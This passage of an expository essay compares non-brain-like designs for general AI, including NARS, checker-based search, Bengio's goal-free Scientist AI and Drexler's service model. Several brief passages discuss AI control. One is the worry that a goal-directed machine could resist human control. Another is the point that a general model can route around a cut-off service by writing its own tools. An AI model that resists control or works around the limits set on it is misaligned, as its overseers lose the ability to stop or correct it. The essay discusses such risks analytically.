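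Bennett recommends combining search, which is exact but slow, with approximation, as in neural networks, which handles messy data but needs many examples. He also thinks learners should choose the least restrictive rule that works, whereas Occam's razor is to choose the simplest. In his experiments with binary arithmetic, choosing the least restrictive rule improved the rate of generalization by 110 to 500 per cent. Binary arithmetic is very different from science, though, and he predicted in the same paper that models built by scaling up approximation, such as GPT-4, would always struggle with novelty. Their successors now solve unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people who solve them. Bennett could answer that these successors are hybrids because they also reason step by step, and he has already classed OpenAI's o3 as a hybrid.

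Wang's definition limits designers the most, because it rules out any design that depends on having enough time and knowledge. He has spent decades working on NARS, a reasoning system meant to satisfy it.

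## What designs for general reasoning copy neither a brain nor a child?

NARS is one of several designs for general reasoning that copy neither the nervous system nor child development. If the mechanism claim is right, a general intelligence must work internally like a brain, so none of these designs can succeed. People who reject the claim usually point out that aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings, though its defenders can also find support in the history of flight.

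### Birds and aeroplanes

The fullest version of the comparison with flight is in Hayes and Ford's 1995 paper *Turing Test Considered Harmful*. Inventors used to put beaks on their flying machines and build flapping wings, which still appeared in a 1911 textbook on aeroplane design. Hayes and Ford think this was a reasonable way to begin, because when nobody knew how birds flew, copying as much of the bird as possible was a way to find out which parts mattered.

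In their account, progress came when engineers stopped imitating birds and set themselves clear functional goals. The Wright brothers treated power, lift, stability and steering as separate problems and solved them one at a time, using equipment unlike anything in birds, such as box kites and launching catapults. The new machines then helped people understand birds. Real wings are too complicated for people to get the idea of an airfoil, the wing shape that produces lift, from them. Experimenters could recognize the airfoil in a gull's wing only after they had discovered it with artificial wings.

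Brooks, in *Steps Toward Super Intelligence II, Beyond the Turing Test*, accepts only part of this story, since the Wrights also took several ideas from birds. He thinks "a little more bird would not be all bad", because aircraft still need long runways or very loud engines. Earlier inventors had wings and engines that seemed good enough, and the Wrights succeeded by solving the one remaining problem, which was controlling the machine. Brooks thinks AGI still needs at least a hundred such insights, whereas some people infer from the analogy that it needs only one.

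The flight analogy refutes one argument for the mechanism claim, that we must copy the brain because it is our only example of general intelligence. Birds and other flying animals were once the only examples of powered flight. But the analogy can't show that intelligence resembles flight in the relevant way. Aeronautical engineers could use aerodynamics to predict how a wing's shape would affect its lift. Hayes and Ford think the theory of computation plays the same role for thinking, but that theory doesn't specify which programs will be generally intelligent. People who copy the brain also lack such a theory, and as Connell and Livingston point out, it's hard to tell which details matter without one.

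### The case for learning from brains

Anthony Zador, who calculated how little of the brain's wiring fits in a genome, wants AI researchers to study brains more closely. *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2023), which he wrote with Turing Award winners Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, among others, describes what AI has already borrowed from research on animals. The convolutional networks that transformed image recognition grew out of David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's work on vision in cats, and reinforcement learning grew out of studies of how animals learn.

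Zador and his co-authors propose an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial animal, either a robot or a simulation, has to behave so much like a living one that observers can't tell the difference. An artificial beaver might have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel to jump through trees. Researchers would start with worms and flies and work up through fish and rodents to primates, comparing each artificial animal with recordings of the real species. Like Brooks, Zador and his co-authors think that matching animals is most of the work, and that the remaining step to human intelligence would be much smaller.

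The test examines only behaviour, so a mechanical beaver that worked nothing like a real one could pass. The group suggests using neuroscience but doesn't make it a condition of success. Their view that brains are the best place to look for ideas is therefore weaker than the mechanism claim. In *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) would require a model's internal activity to match a brain's as closely as one person's brain matches another's. But they want to know whether a machine is a good model of a brain, not whether it is intelligent.

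After a US National Science Foundation workshop in August 2025, Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026) returned to the subject in *NeuroAI and Beyond*. They name three weaknesses of AI that they think larger models alone are unlikely to cure: it handles the physical world badly, stops learning after training, and uses too much energy and data. Some of their remedies concern the body more than the brain. A human fingertip, for example, has about 240 touch receptors per square centimetre, and tendons store and release energy in ways that make walking easier to control. Most robots, by contrast, have rigid bodies designed separately from their software.

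The weaknesses are real, but engineers may not need neuroscience to fix them. Physical Intelligence's robots learned their household tasks without copying the brain's circuits. The brain does use far less energy. The 2023 paper puts the training of GPT-3 at over 1,000 megawatt-hours, which would run a 20-watt brain for about 5,700 years. This is a reason to learn from brains, but it doesn't show that a machine must resemble one, because a machine could have general intelligence and still use too much electricity.

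### Do language models work like brains?

If language models turned out to work like brains without anyone intending it, they would not help opponents of the mechanism claim. Neuroscientists have looked for a resemblance by giving people and models the same text. They record the people's brain activity, fit a simple formula that predicts it from the numbers each layer of the model produces, and test the formula on recordings they held back. A good prediction means that the model and the brain represent some of the same information.

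An influential 2021 study by Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 language models with three sets of brain recordings. GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, predicted all the predictable variation in one set. Many people took this as a sign that brains, like the models, work by predicting the next word.

Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, found that the study's test of its formulas was flawed because sentences from the same passage could appear in both the training and test data. Brain activity changes slowly for reasons that have little to do with the text, so a formula could do well by treating neighbouring sentences as alike. The researchers built a model that contained no language and assumed only that brain activity at nearby moments is similar. Tested the same way, it did as well as GPT-2 XL or better.

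When they held out whole passages instead, GPT-2 XL did beat this empty model. But simpler features could also explain over 80 per cent of what it explained in each dataset. These were the position of the words, the rate at which they arrived and, for one dataset, a fixed list of numbers for each word that ignores context. Hadidi and colleagues limit this conclusion to the three datasets and note that most studies with other data avoid the flaw.

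Some later evidence for a resemblance between language models and the brain is harder to dismiss. *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (Raugel, d'Ascoli and colleagues, 2025) used recordings of how brain activity changed within fractions of a second of each word in three people who had each listened to ten hours of audiobooks. A model's early layers best matched the brain's early responses, and its later layers best matched the later ones. When the researchers averaged nine models, the correlation between a layer's depth and the timing of the brain response it best matched was 0.99. The pattern appeared in models with different designs and was absent before training. In a family of models that differed only in size, the correlation rose from 0.44 in the smallest, which could be chance, to 0.96 in the largest.

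Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, looked for a similar order in space, using data from 112 people who had heard *The Little Prince* in English, Mandarin or French. Models predicted activity in much the same regions in all three languages, but the choice of layer made little difference, and models that use context did not consistently beat fixed word lists.

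The two results may be compatible. Yang and colleagues used scans taken every two seconds, too far apart to show the order that Raugel and colleagues measured. Yang and colleagues also relied mainly on BERT, a model that uses the words both before and after a given word. Raugel and colleagues found that such models match the brain's timing much less well.

Even a close match between an LLM's activity and a brain's wouldn't show that the two compute in the same way. *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity* (2026) explains that a single layer may hold thousands of features, and that a successful prediction doesn't reveal which of them matter. *Linguistics and Human Brain* (2026) treats the match as evidence of shared representation, not a shared mechanism. LLMs and brains probably learn differently too. *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?* (Dietrich,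 Fields and colleagues, 2024) finds no convincing evidence that networks of real neurons use back-propagation, the standard method for adjusting an artificial neural network's weights.

*Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains* found that the brain activity language models predict badly mostly involves social and emotional understanding and physical common sense. Training GPT-2 XL further on these subjects brought it closer to the brain data, so part of the difference comes from what models learn rather than their design.

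In 2025 Andrea de Varda and colleagues reported that reasoning models, which write out steps before they answer, write more on problems that take people longer. Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, changed how much one such model wrote and found hardly any effect on its accuracy in five of six tasks. The model also wrote about as much when adding single-digit numbers as when adding two-digit ones, which people find harder. Vankov and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from examples in which harder problems came with longer solutions.

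Language models therefore seem to share some of the brain's information about language, and perhaps the order in which the brain builds it up, but few of its mechanisms. If the leading models are general, this is evidence against the mechanism claim. Four other kinds of design are still relevant for readers who don't accept that the leading models are general.

### Logic that allows for ignorance

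Ordinary logic begins with axioms, which it treats as certain, and works out what follows. Pei Wang's NARS, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, has no such fixed points. Temple University's *Evidence and Uncertainty*, from his teaching material, says a conclusion is valid if the available evidence supports it, even if it later proves wrong. The program attaches two numbers to every statement:

frequency = positive evidence ÷ all evidence

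confidence = all evidence ÷ (all evidence + k)

Here k is a constant, usually 1 in current versions. For the statement "ravens are black", Temple University's *Measurements of Uncertainty* counts black ravens as positive evidence, ravens of other colours as negative, and everything else as irrelevant. After one black raven, the frequency is 1 and the confidence is 0.5. After a hundred black ravens, the frequency is still 1 but the confidence is 0.99. High confidence means that new evidence will not shift the frequency much, but the frequency may still be far from the truth.

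*Belief Revision in Probability Theory* (Wang, 2013) works through an example from an early version of NARS, with k set to 2. A user tells the system that about 90 per cent of doves fly and that doves are birds, each with a confidence of 0.9. NARS infers by induction that birds fly, with the same frequency of 0.9 as for doves. Because neither premise is certain, the doves count as only 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of a piece of evidence, which gives the conclusion a confidence of 0.81 ÷ (0.81 + 2), or about 0.29. The user then says the same about swans, and finally that penguins are birds and don't fly. Each kind of bird adds another 0.81 to the total evidence.

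| Birds considered | All evidence | Positive evidence | Frequency of "birds fly" | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doves | 0.81 | 0.729 | 0.9 | 0.29 |
| Doves and swans | 1.62 | 1.458 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Doves, swans and penguins | 2.43 | 1.458 | 0.6 | 0.55 |

The penguins lower the statement's frequency without refuting it, and they raise its confidence because they add evidence. The order in which the facts arrive makes no difference. NARS can then apply the result to a particular case. Given that Tweety is a bird, with frequency 1 and confidence 0.9, NARS uses its deduction rule to multiply the numbers and derive that Tweety flies, with frequency 0.6 and confidence of about 0.3.

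Wang uses two numbers because a single probability doesn't show how much evidence supports it. A system might assign a probability of 0.5 because it has no evidence or because it has a lot of evenly balanced evidence, and a new fact should change the first estimate much more than the second. A statistician could answer that probability theory can represent this difference by giving a weight to each possible frequency. Wang also objects that the standard method of updating probabilities works only for statements that already have one, so it can't add a new concept.

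The induction rule looks strange. It counts the three kinds of bird equally, however many of each there are, and 60 per cent is far too low for real birds. *PLN and NARS Often Yield Similar strength × confidence* (2024) notes that the rule differs drastically from anything in ordinary statistics. But it also finds that NARS and PLN, a system based on probability, often give similar results when nobody knows how common each category is, which is the situation Wang designed NARS for.

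Wang (2021), in *A Unified Model of Reasoning and Learning*, treats reasoning and learning as one process. NARS was doing both when it revised its belief about birds, so it has no separate training phase. Sutton also wants a machine without one, but his approach is very different. The NARS design still shows some human influence, since Wang defends its treatment of uncertainty partly by saying that people reason in a similar way.

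*DriftScript* (2026) lists nine levels of the logic, from statements about categories to time, goals and self-monitoring. Several working versions exist, but users have to write their input in an unfamiliar notation called Narsese. *From Natural Language to Executable Narsese* (2026) describes how to translate ordinary sentences into Narsese. The project runs each translated problem through ONA, one of the working versions, and keeps the problem only if ONA gives the known answer. This guarantees a clean set of examples but removes the cases in which the translation or the logic failed.

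Basic parts of the theory are still changing. Xu (2026), in *Anti-Goal Reasoning*, describes a system with a button that causes pain 70% of the time when a light is on, but is followed by no pain 90% of the time overall. Given the goal "no pain", the system relies on the overall figure and concludes that it should press the button even when the light is on. Xu attributes the error to treating avoiding pain as the same thing as pursuing its absence, and proposes a separate kind of goal for things to avoid.

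The main weakness of NARS is that it is hard to supply with enough knowledge. A language model learns from a library's worth of text during pretraining, but someone has to give NARS its facts as statements it can use. Using a language model to translate text into such statements would help, but NARS would then depend on a system trained on human text. NARS has not yet done anything like the range of tasks that language models do.

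### Search with a checker

A second design puts the burden on checking. Finding an answer is often much harder than confirming one. Nobody can see at a glance which two numbers multiply to make 8,051, but anyone can check that 83 × 97 does. A program can exploit this difference as follows:

1. People state the problem in a form that a machine can check.
2. A generator proposes an answer, such as a computer program or a proof.
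3. A checker runs the program on tests, or confirms that every step of the proof follows from the rules.
4. The generator tries again, often with a report of what went wrong, until an answer passes or time runs out.

The method works even if the generator is wrong almost every time, as long as the checker is reliable. For mathematics, the checker is usually a proof assistant such as Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if it can verify each step. AlphaProof used Lean in this way, and some of the famous results of 2026 also have machine-checked proofs. An earlier DeepMind system, FunSearch, had a language model write small programs, scored them automatically and gave the best ones back to the model to improve. In 2023 it found larger cap sets, a kind of mathematical structure, than any previously known. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems also uses a generator and a checker,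 so today's language models already get part of their ability from this design.

This design still depends on people, who choose the problems and definitions and whose writing usually trains the language model that serves as the generator. DeepMind's AlphaGeometry came closer to independence in 2024. Its language model learned only from 100 million computer-generated examples, with no human proofs, and it solved 25 of 30 olympiad geometry problems. But people had still written its rules of deduction and its language for describing figures, and AlphaZero also started from rules that people had made.

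Training the generator on human data affects which answers the search tries first, but not what the checker accepts. The checker will accept a proof that no person would have thought of, or one that no person can follow. The design can therefore exceed human ability even if everything in its generator came from people, which seems more important than whether the design is free of human influence.

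Relying on a checker is a weakness because most problems have none. Nobody can write one for questions such as whether a company should change its prices or how to comfort a friend. Even a proof assistant confirms only that a proof establishes the formal statement, so if people mistranslate the question, it will certify an answer to a different question. Tests of a program cover only the cases someone thought to include.

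Some researchers are trying to extend checking to everyday reasoning. *PCRLLM* (2025) requires a language model to reason in steps that follow the rules of Wang's logic. The logic can also combine conclusions from several models that disagree, treating each as evidence. Such a checker can catch bad inferences but not false premises.

### Inference without goals

Yoshua Bengio signed the 2023 appeal for neuroscience, but his best-known proposal since then doesn't copy an animal. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues describe a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world and answer questions without pursuing goals in it. They worried that a very capable machine with its own goals might resist human control.

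The system would have two parts. A world model proposes explanations of the data and gives each a probability, and an inference engine uses all of them to answer questions. The probability of an answer is

P(answer | data) = Σ P(answer | explanation) × P(explanation | data)

added up over all the explanations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone asks whether a new chemical process will cause an accident. One explanation of the process has a probability of 0.95 and implies an accident risk of 0.1 per cent. Another has a probability of 0.05 and implies a risk of 40 per cent. The answer is 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.4, or about 2.1 per cent. A system that kept only its favourite explanation would have answered 0.1 per cent and missed nearly all of the danger.

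Bengio and colleagues suggest using such a system as a guardrail. Another AI proposes an action, the Scientist AI estimates the chance that the action will do harm, and a separate rule blocks it if that chance is too high.

Human writing would still be a large part of the Scientist AI's data. A language model learns to produce the sort of thing that people write, whereas the Scientist AI would treat a sentence as an observation that someone wrote it and look for explanations. The sentence might be true, or the writer might have been mistaken or trying to sell something. This partly answers Sutton's complaint that pretraining teaches a machine what people would say and not what will happen.

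The 2025 paper sets out a research plan, and Bengio started a nonprofit called LawZero that year to pursue it. Like AIXI, the plan calls for a sum over every possible explanation, which nobody can compute, so a neural network would have to approximate it. The approximation could be wrong in exactly the unusual cases where people would want a guardrail.

The other difficulty is that someone could repeatedly ask which step would be most likely to achieve a goal and carry out each answer. The person and the system together would then be an agent. The design removes goals from the machine but can't prevent a user from supplying them, and Bengio and colleagues recognize that people could misuse the system in this way.

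Whether such a system would be a general intelligence depends on the definition. Sutton would say no, because it has no goals, and Legg and Hutter could object, as they did to the C-test, that it never acts. A definition based on the range of questions a machine can answer would include it.

### Many specialized systems

Eric Drexler, best known for his writing on nanotechnology, questions whether general intelligence has to be in one machine. Hornigold's *Less Like Us* explains Drexler's model, Comprehensive AI Services. Drexler thinks that picturing AGI as a single agent with a goal comes close to treating it as a person. AI developers build separate programs for separate services, such as translating, recommending music and diagnosing disease.

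In Drexler's model, developers keep adding and improving services. Improving software is itself a service, so AI speeds up the process, but people and companies decide what to build. Eventually the services cover so many tasks that together they amount to a general intelligence. A central program takes each request and finds the services that can handle it, much as a search engine finds pages. Drexler considers this safer than a single superintelligent agent because people can stop a system from doing something by cutting off its access to the relevant service.

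Dietrich and colleagues point out that people nearly always think with help, whether from a shopping list, a laptop or a coworker, and conclude that any feasible AGI will combine machines and people. In their view, AI should make up for human weaknesses, and copying human abilities is pointless because there is no shortage of humans. The machines would still need some social understanding, at least enough to know when to ask for help and whom to ask.

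Drexler's model runs into the fact that general systems have overtaken specialized ones in several fields:

- In medicine, Google had trained Med-PaLM 2 specially to answer medical questions. In 2023 Microsoft researchers found that GPT-4, a general model, beat it on nine standard sets of questions when they prompted it carefully.
- At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof and a newer version of AlphaGeometry reached the silver-medal standard. People had to translate the problems into formal language, and some solutions took days. A year later a version of Gemini, Google's general model, reached the gold standard in ordinary language within the contest's time limit.

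In both cases the task consists of words and symbols, and general models had seen plenty of related text. Specialized models have lasted longer on other kinds of data. AlphaFold learned from roughly 170,000 experimentally determined protein structures, and in 2026 Goldfeder and colleagues still presented it as their best case for specialization. In robotics, too, software trained for movement is still ahead of language models.

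Developers have combined the two approaches. A general model can run AlphaFold as a tool without being able to predict a protein's shape itself, just as other software handled balance for a humanoid robot steered by language models. This is much like Drexler's network of services, except that the central program is a general model rather than a search engine, and is often the most capable part of the system.

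That difference weakens his argument about safety. Cutting off a service works only if the program in the middle can't do the job another way. GPT-6 Astra wrote its own maze solvers for ARC Prize's games, so taking away a ready-made one would not have stopped it.
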